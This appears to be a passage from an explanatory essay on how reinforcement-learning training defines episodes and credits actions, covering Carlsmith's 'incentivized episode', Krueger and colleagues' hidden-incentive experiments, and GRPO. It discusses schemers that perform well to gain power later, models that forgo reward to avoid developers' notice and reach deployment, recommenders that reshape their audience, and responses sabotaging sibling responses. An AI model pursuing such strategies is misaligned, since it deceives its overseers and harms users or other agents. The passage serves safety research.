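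A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long programming task exceeds this limit, the model has to continue from a shortened record of its work. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used in training the open model GLM-5.2. When the remaining space falls below about 10,000 tokens, the model writes a summary and continues in a fresh context that contains the summary and, usually, its last two exchanges with the environment. In training, this can happen up to three times per task.

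The software treats each stretch between summaries as a separate training sample, but the environment doesn't reset between stretches, so the half-edited files are still there. Every stretch and every summary receives the same score, given at the end of the task, so by Mallen's definition the whole task is one episode. Li and colleagues don't reward summaries separately, because a designer's measure of quality might miss details that matter later. When the researchers kept the acting model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate on a benchmark of software tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

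The breaks also distort how far away the reward appears. Even with a discount factor of 1, PPO's usual method multiplies the direct effect of a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every token between the choice and the reward, and relies on estimates for the rest. Suppose the factor is 0.9999 and the model makes a choice 1,000 tokens before the end of a stretch, and the task ends 20,000 tokens after that stretch. Placing the final reward at the end of the stretch would leave 90% of its direct effect instead of the correct 12%. CompactionRL multiplies in the missing factor for the tokens after the stretch. Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation, which they chose because an exact calculation would prevent the stretches from being processed in parallel.

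Other methods assign credit to different choices. In SUPO, as *ContextPilot* (2026) describes it, the model again writes its own summaries and is trained on both the summaries and its tool use. *MaxIM* (2026) trains only a summarizer, while a separate, frozen model acts. The frozen model's actions affect the reward, but training doesn't update that model, so its actions are part of the summarizer's environment. *ReSum* (2026) branches a run into a tree at the points where the model summarizes, then compares the branches to assign credit more finely than a single final score allows.

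Some agents keep notes in a file outside the context. *ACM* (2026) describes ACE, a design in which the agent keeps a "playbook" that it adds to and rewrites across turns. A file like this could also outlast the task and carry information into later ones. If each task's reward trains only the actions in that task, the reward from a later task does not reinforce the earlier action of writing a note that helped with it.

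### Several attempts as one unit

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model to get better over several attempts at a task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, which gives the model up to three attempts from the same starting state. After each failure, the model writes a reflection, which stays in its context for the next attempt. The return for an action is the reward from the rest of the current attempt plus the reward from later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt.

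If the first two attempts fail and the third earns a reward of 1, actions in the third attempt have a return of 1, those in the second 0.6 and those in the first 0.36 (ignoring any discounting within an attempt). Ordinary training would give the first two attempts a return of 0. LaMer can therefore reinforce a first attempt that fails but reveals where things are. It also trains each reflection on the reward from the next attempt. With the same number of attempts per update, its success rates were 11 to 19 percentage points higher than those of ordinary reinforcement learning on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site.

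The environment resets between attempts, but actions are still credited with rewards from later attempts, though not from earlier ones. An action in the first attempt is credited with the reward from all three, while an action in the third is credited only with the reward from that attempt. By Mallen's definition, the size of an episode therefore depends on which action we start from.

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls each attempt an episode and the whole run a "meta-episode". It rewards each attempt for improvement, measured as its score minus the previous attempt's score. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, the score of the last attempt. The model therefore has little incentive to do well early on, and on the shopping site its success rate rose from 66% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth. Early scores still count somewhat,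 because MAGE discounts later attempts by a factor of 0.6. A success on the first attempt adds 1 to the return and takes off 0.6 through the second attempt's reward, so it keeps a weight of 0.4.

### Streams of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents that learn from one long stream of experience. They argue that language models have mostly learned from short exchanges, with little carrying over from one to the next, and that this rules out goals that take months, such as improving a user's health or discovering a new material. A step towards such a goal may be worth taking even if it at first brings no benefit or does harm. They also want rewards to come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, because human raters who judge advice before seeing its results can reward only what they already appreciate.

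They write that current agents aim exclusively for outcomes within the current episode. This fairly describes which outcomes count in training, but the agents' own aims may be different, as in the coin example.

Silver and Sutton's essay is a proposal and reports no experiment. Because a stream may never end, its rewards may never be totalled, so they look to bootstrapping methods, which estimate future reward from incomplete sequences. Yang, Jiang and colleagues list bootstrapping among the techniques that language-model training has largely left unexplored, so the field would have to start using it again before it could carry out the proposal. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

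Removing the breaks between episodes doesn't guarantee that an agent will give much weight to distant rewards, either. An endless stream is a continuing task, so it usually needs a discount factor below 1. If the health agent acts once a day with γ = 0.99, an improvement six months away counts for about 16% of its value. If it acts once a minute with the same factor, even an improvement one day away counts for practically nothing.

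## The chosen episode and the period to which training responds

A designer who says that an agent's episodes last ten minutes may mean only that the environment resets every ten minutes. The period over which training credits an action with later rewards can be longer or shorter than that. LaMer credits an action with rewards from later attempts, even though the environment resets between attempts. When a grader scores each of a chatbot's replies separately, training credits a reply only with its own score, even if the conversation continues.

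Carlsmith therefore uses "intuitive episode" for a natural-seeming unit that designers have chosen to call an episode and reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's exchange with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the training update.

People choose the intuitive episode, and the learning algorithm need not treat it as a unit. The textbook definition says an episode runs from a starting state to a terminal state, but leaves open how to choose those states. Designers tend to pick a unit whose end looks like a natural limit, because they give reward there, the environment resets, and the agent's earlier actions have no obvious way of affecting what comes next. The intuitive episode then often matches the incentivized episode, but it doesn't have to.

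Carlsmith's example of a mismatch comes from the first stage of language-model training, in which the model learns to predict text. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses its internal results from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so training adjusts the computation at the tenth token partly according to how much it helped with the fiftieth. Someone might call each single-token prediction an episode, since each gets its own score, but training can still push the model to prepare for text beyond that episode.

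In *Scheming AIs*, "episode" normally means the incentivized episode. Carlsmith thinks this is the best unit for separating schemers, which perform well in training in order to gain power later, from other models. But he worries about the choice because most people who use the word mean something closer to the intuitive episode. A reader might be reassured that a game lasts only ten minutes without checking whether the training update ignores what happens after that.

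### How long the period lasts

The incentivized episode starts at a particular action, so its length can differ from one action to the next. If REINFORCE trains the coin-collecting agent in ten-minute runs, the incentivized episode for an action four minutes into a run is the remaining six minutes, while for an action nine minutes in it is only the last minute.

Carlsmith gives an upper limit on the length of the incentivized episode that requires no knowledge of the algorithm. If training starts on January 1, 2023 and ends on July 1, the episode can last at most six months, because no update made by July 1 can depend on what happened afterwards. By the same reasoning, the limit for an action on June 1 is one month.

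The true period may be much shorter, because a consequence influences training only if it affects a reward and the algorithm uses that reward to adjust the behaviour that led to it. Suppose a chatbot gives a user career advice in January, a grader scores the advice within a minute, and the user loses a job in March because of it. If nobody revisits the score, the lost job has no effect on whether training reinforces or discourages that advice.

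The period can also be longer than a designer intended. If the company later learns about the job, lowers the old score and trains on the corrected record, March falls inside the incentivized episode. If the company keeps training the model on conversations with users after release, as Carlsmith generally assumes, training may have no fixed end date, such as July 1, from which to calculate a limit.

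In a loose sense, an action causally affects almost everything that happens later in training. An action in January influences the next update, which changes the policy, and so changes what the agent does in February and every update after that. But a later event belongs to the action's incentivized episode only if it changes how strongly training favours that action. To test this in the coin world, we could keep the first ten minutes exactly as they were and, in the eleventh, either fill the room with coins or empty it. If training favours the earlier actions equally in both cases, the eleventh minute lies outside their incentivized episode. It isn't always easy to tell where an incentivized episode ends, and experiments with simple agents have found learning algorithms that favour reward in later episodes by less obvious routes.

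### Longer aims than the training period

Only events within the incentivized episode can affect the update, but an agent can still come to care about events outside that episode. In a coin world without mines, the ten-minute aim and the unlimited aim can earn the same reward, so the update would not replace either with the other.

An unlimited aim might survive even if it reduces reward somewhat. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the room training leaves for agents that get less reward than they could. Suppose the agent with the unlimited aim digs a mine in one run out of a hundred and collects five fewer coins in that run. Its average falls by only 0.05 coins per run, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. More training would make the difference easier to detect and leave less slack.

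Carlsmith also compares training to evolution. Natural selection has operated for a few billion years, so it can't have responded to what anyone's actions will cause in a trillion years. Yet some people try to influence what happens that far ahead. The comparison shows that a selection process can produce aims that extend far beyond anything it has responded to. It doesn't show how often gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, would do so.

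Suppose both aims earn the same reward, but training regularly produces the unlimited one because it is simpler for the network to represent. Carlsmith accepts that someone could describe this as training "selecting for" the unlimited aim. He doesn't count it as direct pressure, because an agent with the ten-minute aim could earn just as much and would face no push to change. Later coins also play no part in the selection, since the agent would have come to want them even if the world had always ended after ten minutes.

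### Cases that strain the definition

The distinction gets harder to maintain when the longer aim earns more reward. Carlsmith imagines that "coins over all time" might be simpler in a way that leaves the agent more capacity to find coins. Suppose the agent with the ten-minute aim spends effort tracking the clock and collects 58 coins, while the agent with the unlimited aim collects 60. The update now favours the unlimited aim because it earned more reward.

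Carlsmith agrees that in this case it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer aim. He still calls the aim "beyond-episode" because it concerns coins that cannot affect the update. The two extra coins that made the difference both arrived within the ten minutes.

A designer might also want an agent with long-term aims but not have time to wait for long-term results. Carlsmith's example is a company that wants a model to maximize its profit over many years. A supervisor looks at each action soon after the model takes it and gives a high reward if the action seems likely to raise long-term profit. The model might learn to aim at the supervisor's score. But if the supervisor judges well enough, the policy that earns the most reward could be one that aims at long-term profit.

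Profits in later years do not affect these rewards, so the incentivized episode ends soon after each action. Training still favours a model that thinks years ahead. Carlsmith is unsure whether long-term profit should count as the goal the designer specified or as a goal the model learned instead, and he thinks little depends on the answer.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, is a real method with a similar structure, which Google DeepMind researcher David Lindner discussed in an interview with Filan (2025). It trains each action against a human's sense of whether the action is generally good. The optimization is myopic because it doesn't credit an action with later rewards, but the human can consider distant effects when deciding whether to approve.

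Carlsmith considers the extreme case of a supervisor who predicts perfectly. Suppose an agent acts at one o'clock and its action brings in coins at five. In ordinary training, the designer counts the coins at five and updates the agent at six. In the alternative, at two the supervisor predicts how many coins will come in, and the update follows at three. If the prediction is always right, the two updates are identical. Carlsmith concedes that if the incentivized episode runs until five in ordinary training, it plausibly should in the alternative too. He nonetheless reserves the term "incentivized episode" for ordinary causal influence, in which the consequence comes before the update.

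If we add a thief who takes the coins at half past four, an update at six reflects the theft, but an update at three has to rely on the supervisor's prediction. If the supervisor didn't foresee the theft, the earlier update credits the agent for coins that never arrived. A perfect predictor would have foreseen it, so the two updates would be the same. The restriction therefore makes a practical difference only because real predictions can be wrong.

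A learned estimate of future reward can take the supervisor's place. When the algorithm treats a time limit as a truncation, the agent with the breakable machine learns to leave it running because the estimate predicts future points, even though the reset prevents this machine from ever producing them.

Those points cannot have caused the update, because they never existed. If we count only the consequences of this particular action, the incentivized episode ends at the cutoff. But the algorithm learned its estimate from earlier steps and runs, in which machines that the agent left running did keep producing points. If we count the consequences of similar actions elsewhere in training, the period extends past the cutoff until discounting leaves later points with little weight. Carlsmith's definition favours the shorter period because it concerns the consequences of the model's own action,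 but the longer period is a better guide to what the agent learns.

### The "incentivizing episode" objection

Carlsmith also published this part of the report as a post on the online forum LessWrong. In a comment on the post, a reader argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept.

Carlsmith also describes the incentivized episode as a period for which we know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure the model to care about anything later. The commenter objects that we don't know this about any period. Events after training ends cannot influence training, but training could still pressure the model to care about them. If the episode had to include everything that training might pressure a model to care about, it could last forever.

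The commenter would prefer the name "incentivizing episode". By definition, the events in this period provide the incentives, but what they incentivize the model to care about is a separate question. We should expect them to encourage the model to care about the episode itself, though they may also encourage it to care about other things.

To show this, the commenter imagines a designer who picks any date and rewards a model for signs that it cares about what happens after that date. The signs could be behaviour or, given superb tools for reading the inside of a neural network, the patterns that make up the caring itself. Rewarding those patterns would be more direct than waiting for later consequences and rewarding them. Yet by Carlsmith's definition, this training would put no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after the episode, so the commenter concludes that the definition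 is misleading at best. The example is contrived, as the commenter says, but milder effects of the same kind could arise without anyone planning or noticing them, and a definition can't rule them out.

The commenter also doubts that directness matters. If you keep a number x small, you also keep x² small, and it makes no difference which of them you were adjusting. Similarly, an update to the network affects what the model does both during the episode and afterwards. The later effects are harder to predict, but the commenter considers them no less direct. In the commenter's view, the important question is how robustly good performance within the episode goes together with caring about what comes later.

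Training can favor beyond-episode goals even when a model can earn equally high reward without one. Suppose a quarter of the models that training could produce have such goals, but half of the models that earn high reward do. Selecting for high reward then doubles the share of models with beyond-episode goals. The commenter expects this weaker kind of pressure to be common, and cases where high reward strictly requires a beyond-episode goal to be rare. The pressure would exist even if designers counteracted it by adding situations in which acting on the beyond-episode goal reduces reward.

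### Which parts of the objection stand

Carlsmith's own text already answers much of this objection. He describes cases in which training pressures a model towards a longer-term aim, including the profit supervisor. He also warns that designers could use predictions to train agents with long horizons even when the incentivized episode is fairly short. On this reading, "beyond-episode" describes how far ahead a goal reaches and leaves open whether training will produce it. Carlsmith admits that a precise definition might be tricky, and he encourages others to look for one but doesn't attempt it himself.

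This reply keeps the causal boundary, but the claim about training pressure no longer holds "by definition". If training on predicted profit directly pressures a model to care about the distant future, then the end of the incentivized episode doesn't guarantee the end of that pressure. The commenter is right about this, and "incentivizing episode" is the more accurate name because it describes where the causes of the update lie without implying what the model aims at.

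The example of rewarding signs of caring also works, and it is less contrived than the commenter suggests. A supervisor who can tell whether a model is really optimizing for long-term profit, and rewards it for doing so, is already rewarding signs of caring about the future, without needing tools for reading the network.

The correction matters because Carlsmith relies on the phrase when he discusses whether models will develop beyond-episode goals. He says the most salient reason against expecting such goals to arise naturally is that, by definition, the gradients do not directly pressure the model to have them. A weaker claim is still true. Consequences that come too late to affect the update cannot themselves lead to the model being rewarded for caring about them. Any pressure towards caring about them has to come from something earlier, such as a supervisor's judgement or a reduction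 in mental effort. How common that pressure is remains an empirical question. The commenter doesn't claim to know how often it outweighs the pressure towards goals that stay within the episode, and accepts that the correction may have little effect on Carlsmith's wider conclusions.

The argument that directness doesn't matter is less convincing. The value of x always determines x², but a supervisor's forecast of a company's profit can be wrong. Suppose a model can choose between two plans. The supervisor expects plan A to make $5 million over five years and plan B to make $4 million. A would actually make $2 million, while the forecast for B is correct. Training on the forecasts favours A, whereas training that waited five years for the accounts would favour B. Repeating the training on forecasts will not expose the mistake, because the real profits arrive too late to change any reward.

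The mistake also affects which aims training favours. Suppose the model knows the true figures. If it wants long-term profit, it chooses B and gets a lower reward than if it wants the supervisor's approval and chooses A. Each error of this sort that the model can spot pushes training towards the approval-seeker, whose aim may extend no further than the next score. A designer who trains on forecasts, hoping to get an agent with long-term aims, therefore depends on the forecasts being good but has no later results during training to check them against.

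## When learning favours reward in later episodes

Some agents can affect the next episode. A coding agent may leave files on a machine that the next task also uses, and a news recommender that shows a reader one kind of article today may change what that reader clicks on tomorrow. When the designer sets training to credit each action only with reward from its own episode, some algorithms will not teach an agent to give up reward now for more reward in a later episode, but others still can.

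Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small game to test which algorithms learn to favour reward in later episodes. Their wider concern was recommenders. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, and designers usually want only better predictions. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise performance. They call it "revealed" if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and experience, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. A designer may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, and a change of algorithm can then reveal it even though the reward stays the same.

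### A game against one's own last move

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In this version the agent's opponent is its own previous move, which it can't see. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

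Defecting always raises the reward on the current step by 1/2 and lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2.

The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so each step is its own episode and the incentivized episode contains only that step's reward. A learning algorithm passes the test if its agents defect, because an agent that cooperates has learned to invest in a later episode, which γ = 0 was supposed to prevent.

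### Why REINFORCE learns to defect

The agent's policy has one parameter, θ, and the agent defects with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With γ = 0, REINFORCE multiplies the current step's reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's move. That gradient is 1 − p if the agent defects and −p if it cooperates.

Let q be the probability that the previous move was to cooperate. Defecting then earns q − 1/2 on average and cooperating earns q − 1. The agent defects with probability p and cooperates with probability 1 − p, so the average change in θ is

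η [ p(1 − p)(q − 1/2) − (1 − p)p(q − 1) ] = η p(1 − p)/2

The q cancels out, and the result is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the average update makes defecting more likely however often the agent has cooperated in the past.

An agent that defects with probability p earns an average of −p/2 per step in the long run. Gradient ascent on this average would change θ in proportion to −p(1 − p)/2, but REINFORCE with γ = 0 changes θ by the same amount in the opposite direction, towards defection. If the return also included later rewards, the factor of 1/2 in the update would become 1/2 − γ, and the agent would learn to cooperate whenever γ was above 0.5. In the experiments with γ = 0, agents trained by REINFORCE alone learned to defect, as the derivation predicts.

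### Good luck from an earlier move

Carlsmith discusses a similar game with larger stakes. Each day the agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. As he understood it, simple policy-gradient methods learn to defect here, but he was unsure why. An agent that cooperated yesterday gets more reward than it expected in today's episode. If the algorithm strengthens whatever comes before a better-than-expected reward, it might strengthen the cooperative policy that led to that reward.

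Suppose the agent cooperates half the time, so that half its episodes are good ones. Its average reward is then 5.5, and subtracting this as a baseline gives the following weights:

| Episode | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Good (the previous agent cooperated) | 10 − 5.5 = +4.5 | 11 − 5.5 = +5.5 |
| Bad (the previous agent defected) | 0 − 5.5 = −5.5 | 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 |

Carlsmith is right that when the agent cooperates in a good episode, the individual update makes cooperating more likely. But the agent is just as likely to defect in a good episode, and then the update strengthens defecting slightly more. In bad episodes, the update weakens cooperating slightly more than it weakens defecting. On average, good and bad episodes make defecting more likely by the same amount.

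The inherited part of the reward is the same whichever move the agent makes. Its coefficient in the average update is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p, which is zero. The inherited part therefore makes the updates noisier without favouring either move. With GRPO, the responses in a group usually start from the same state as well as the same prompt, so subtracting the group average removes the inherited part completely.

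This argument requires the current action to be independent of the inherited state, given the policy. That condition is met if the agent makes a fresh random choice each time, even if its past actions have shaped the policy. The argument also holds if the agent can see the inherited state, as long as the update uses the probability of each action given what the agent saw.

Independence fails if the agent's moves come in runs that the update doesn't account for. Suppose the agent picks a move at random and repeats it for ten episodes, while the algorithm treats all ten as separate choices. In Krueger and colleagues' game, most cooperative moves and most defections then follow a move of the same kind. Cooperating earns −0.05 on average and defecting −0.45, so the update favours cooperating.

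Independence also fails if the algorithm pools records from different policies without correcting for the differences. Suppose one agent cooperates 95% of the time and another defects 95% of the time, and each contributes the same number of steps:

| Record | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating agent | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting agent | −0.95 | −0.45 |
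| Both together | about −0.10 | about −0.41 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more in each agent's own record, but cooperating looks better in the pooled record because most of the cooperative moves came from the agent that kept putting itself in good states. Methods such as PPO reweight recent experience to allow for changes in the policy since the agent collected it, which should keep this effect small. But Q-learning can mix experience from different periods of an agent's own behaviour.

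### How Q-learning can cooperate

With γ = 0, the Q-learning formula no longer includes an estimate of future reward. In Krueger and colleagues' version, each action's value is the average reward it has earned so far. Because the agent can't see its previous move, it stores only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It takes the action with the higher value, except on one step in ten, when it chooses at random and so takes the action with the lower value on about 5% of all steps.

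While the agent is mostly cooperating, the true averages are −0.05 for cooperating and 0.45 for defecting (first row of the table above). An agent that knew both figures would defect. But this agent tries defecting only about once in twenty steps, so a low initial estimate for defecting takes a long time to rise.

Once the estimate for defecting passes the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. Its first defection earns 1/2, but each one after that earns −1/2 because it follows another defection. The true average for defecting falls towards −0.45. The agent now updates its estimate for defecting on nearly every step, so that estimate soon drops below the one for cooperating, which has hardly changed. The agent then goes back to cooperating, and the process can start again.

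In the runs where this happened, both values stayed near −0.07. If both actions average −0.07, so does the agent's reward per step, which is minus half the fraction of steps on which it defects. The agent must therefore have defected about 14% of the time and cooperated about 86%. This agrees with the experiment, in which agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of the five runs shown in the main results.

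The effect depended on how the agents started. The researchers gave each agent one invented memory of defecting and receiving −1/2, and set its first inherited state to "cooperated". With this start, 10 of 30 runs, including the three above, ended in mostly cooperative behaviour, whereas agents without this kind of start always learned to defect. The cooperation continued in longer runs of 50,000 steps, though the researchers have not proved that it would last indefinitely. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore later episodes, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary Q-learning agents to cooperate.

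*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the theory behind results like this, in environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. For example, if other drivers know that a self-driving car is cautious, they may cut in front of it more often. The paper proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn action values, including Q-learning, can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one whose chosen actions all have the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy.

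One example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses between taking one box and taking two, and a predictor has filled the boxes according to the agent's policy. In one version, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking two earns 5. Once the boxes are filled, however, taking two earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the agent's policy, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

The prisoner's dilemma against one's own previous move has the same structure. Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating whatever the policy, so constant defection is the only ratifiable policy. The cooperative Q-learning agents don't contradict the theorem, because they keep switching between the two moves and never settle on a policy. The theorem also assumes that the agent eventually stops choosing actions it considers worse, whereas Krueger and colleagues kept the rate of random moves constant. Bell and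 colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for future work.

### Selecting among many learners

Designers sometimes add an outer loop, a slower selection process around the main learning algorithm. Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which a designer trains 1,000 agents on the video game StarCraft. Each agent plays 100 games, with ordinary updates along the way, and the designer keeps the agent that does best in the final game. If agents could sacrifice reward in earlier games to do better in the last one, this selection would favour those that did.

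Population-based training, one such method, runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After each interval of a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues applied it to agents learning their game by REINFORCE with γ = 0, and ranked them by their reward on the last step of each interval.

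With this outer loop, large populations often learned to cooperate. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, the larger ones failed the test more often. The researchers had expected this, because a larger group is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner whose policy can then spread. Shorter intervals also led to more failures, because the outer loop intervened more often.

An outer loop can have this effect because it ranks learners after their earlier moves have had time to affect their reward. A learner that defects with probability p earns −p/2 on average on the last step, so the ranking favours learners with a low p. Between rankings, REINFORCE pushes p back up.

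But the agents also cooperated when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop saw no more of the future than REINFORCE did. Krueger and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with five agents that have no learning algorithm of their own. After each step, population-based training copies the best agent's policy onto the worst agent. All five are cooperating when agent 1 suddenly switches to defecting. The first two rows below follow their example, and the rest apply the same rules:

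| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 onto agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 onto agent 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator onto agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator onto agent 1 (no change) |
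| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator onto agent 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator onto agent 2 (no change) |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | |

Defecting spreads at first because a new defector still benefits from its own earlier cooperation. One step later that benefit is gone, and the defectors fall behind the agents that kept cooperating. The outer loop compares different policies, and a policy that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so it has usually inherited a good state. The same correlation made cooperating look better in the pooled record.

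Krueger and colleagues therefore propose two mechanisms, optimizing over a longer period and exploiting the correlation between an agent's policy and the state it inherits, and they tested each separately. To test the longer period, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step. They tested the correlation with the Q-learning experiment, which had no outer loop and ignored all later reward. Either mechanism can therefore produce cooperation without the other, but these experiments don't show how much each contributes under population-based training.

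The researchers found a similar pattern in a prediction task without any reinforcement learning. A model had to guess two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so guessing zero for both gave the smallest expected squared error. Guessing above 0.5 for the second number added at least 0.25 to that error, but it made the first number exactly zero, and so perfectly predictable, on the next round. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this, while models in large populations often did.

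### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping, a way to hide the incentive again. The learners rotate among the copies of the environment, moving to a new one after every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the extra point goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. The outer loop ranks learners against each other, so a learner that cooperates helps a rival.

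The method works best when there are more environments than steps in the interval, because no learner returns to an environment before the next round of selection. It also requires that the copies don't affect each other. In both the game and the prediction task, it brought behaviour close to what the researchers saw without an outer loop. It kept every Q-learning agent from becoming mostly cooperative. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

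One possible reason for this exception is that copying makes the learners more alike. Once a cooperative policy has spread through a small group, a cooperator is likely to take over an environment from another cooperator. Cooperating is then again correlated with inheriting good states, even though each agent's sacrifice benefits a different agent.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article to see whether these effects might appear in a more realistic setting. A small neural network learned to predict which article a reader would click on, and its predictions determined the top article. Seeing an article on a topic always increased the reader's interest in that topic. Readers who liked the top article became more likely to return, so the audience gradually shifted towards the types of reader that the site served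 best.

The researchers compared recommenders trained with and without population-based training over 20 trials. They used 20 learners and, in population-based training, selected among them by accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests changed faster and by more, and the mix of readers also changed faster.

Some of that extra change could have come from better predictions, so the researchers also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, those trained with selection changed their audience more, but at low accuracy they changed it less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive. However, this comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of selection from the effect of better predictions, because a more uniform audience is easier to predict. A recommender may have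 reached a given accuracy partly because its audience had already changed.

Here, context swapping had no clear effect on how much the audience changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think it is unsuitable for this task because the audiences of the different copies of the site become less alike over time, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in every copy, so what a learner has learned still applies when it moves.

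Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. They built the audience changes into it, so we can't use it to estimate how much real recommenders change their readers. It is mainly useful for showing that selecting for accuracy alone can increase such changes.

### Weaker outer loops

Most developers of large models try several training runs, tune the settings and release the version that does best, although few train a thousand copies and repeatedly replace the worst ones. Carlsmith notes that researchers who experiment with learning algorithms and keep the ones that work are also running a kind of outer loop. He expects this selection pressure to be weak compared with gradient descent, and thinks it is reasonable to ignore it when estimating how likely models are to scheme.

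The experiments give this view some support, since population-based training needed large populations and short intervals to produce much cooperation. Population-based training also has advantages over ordinary tuning because it copies a successful learner's weights as well as its settings, and does so many times during a single run. A developer who compares ten finished runs chooses among them only once.

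A single choice between agents can still matter if they differ in the right setting, such as the discount factor γ. Suppose a developer trains ten agents on the prisoner's dilemma, each with a different γ, and keeps the one with the highest long-run reward. The agents with γ below 0.5 learn to defect and end up with −1/2 per step, while those with γ above 0.5 learn to cooperate and end up with 0. The developer will therefore keep one of the cooperators. The developer's selection, which is the outer loop, produces a cooperative agent by choosing an inner algorithm that learns to cooperate.

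The measure a developer uses to choose between versions of a model can also favour reward in later episodes. Suppose two versions of a chatbot both receive a separate reward for each conversation. One gives the best answers it can and averages 0.80 throughout a month of testing. The other gives slightly worse answers but encourages its users to ask easier questions, so its average starts at 0.78 and reaches 0.85 by the end of the month. If the developer compares only the final week's conversations, the second version scores higher. Testing both versions on users who had never talked to either would remove that advantage.

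Developers also reject models that behave badly in tests. In the essay from Redwood Research, Mallen argues that this selects for something other than reward. A model that takes high reward in a way that alarms its developers may not reach deployment, while a model that gives up the reward to avoid notice may. Developers make this decision after the training episode has ended, so it is another way that giving up reward now could benefit a model later. The strength of this pressure would depend on how many models developers reject and how much those models differ, and Mallen measures neither.

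### Rivalry between sibling responses

Training can also favour effects on episodes that run at the same time. Mallen points out that if a model trained with GRPO found a way for one response to sabotage the other responses to the same prompt, training would reinforce the sabotage.

GRPO gives a right answer more weight when more of the other answers in its group are wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when answers are either right or wrong, this weight is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. If one of two right answers in a group of eight could make the other fail, its weight would rise from about 1.73 to 2.65.

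When all eight answers are right, the weights are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses what happens if a designer adds invented failures to such a group. One added failure gives each right answer a weight of about 0.33, and eight give it about 0.97, though the answers haven't changed. A sibling's real failure would have the same kind of effect. Larger weights don't necessarily improve performance, according to the paper.

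Training could favour sabotage even when it loses the response some reward. Gao and colleagues showed that GRPO with eight responses weights an action's effect on each sibling's reward by −1/7. If an action lowers its own response's reward by 0.1 and one sibling's reward from 1 to 0, its net credit is −0.1 + 1/7, or about +0.04, so training slightly favours it.

Some rewards create rivalry between responses without any sabotage. If a response's reward is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats, the group's average reward is the same whatever the policy does. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO nevertheless amplifies this part of the reward, by a factor of 8/7 for a group of eight. If every response receives the same reward, such as a point when at least one answer in the group is right, subtracting the group's average cancels it, so a response gets no credit for helping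 the group succeed.

In ordinary training, siblings cannot interfere with each other. The risk is greater for agents that share a computer. If eight coding agents use one test server, an agent that overloads the server after passing its own tests could make the others fail. Running each agent in its own isolated environment would prevent this.

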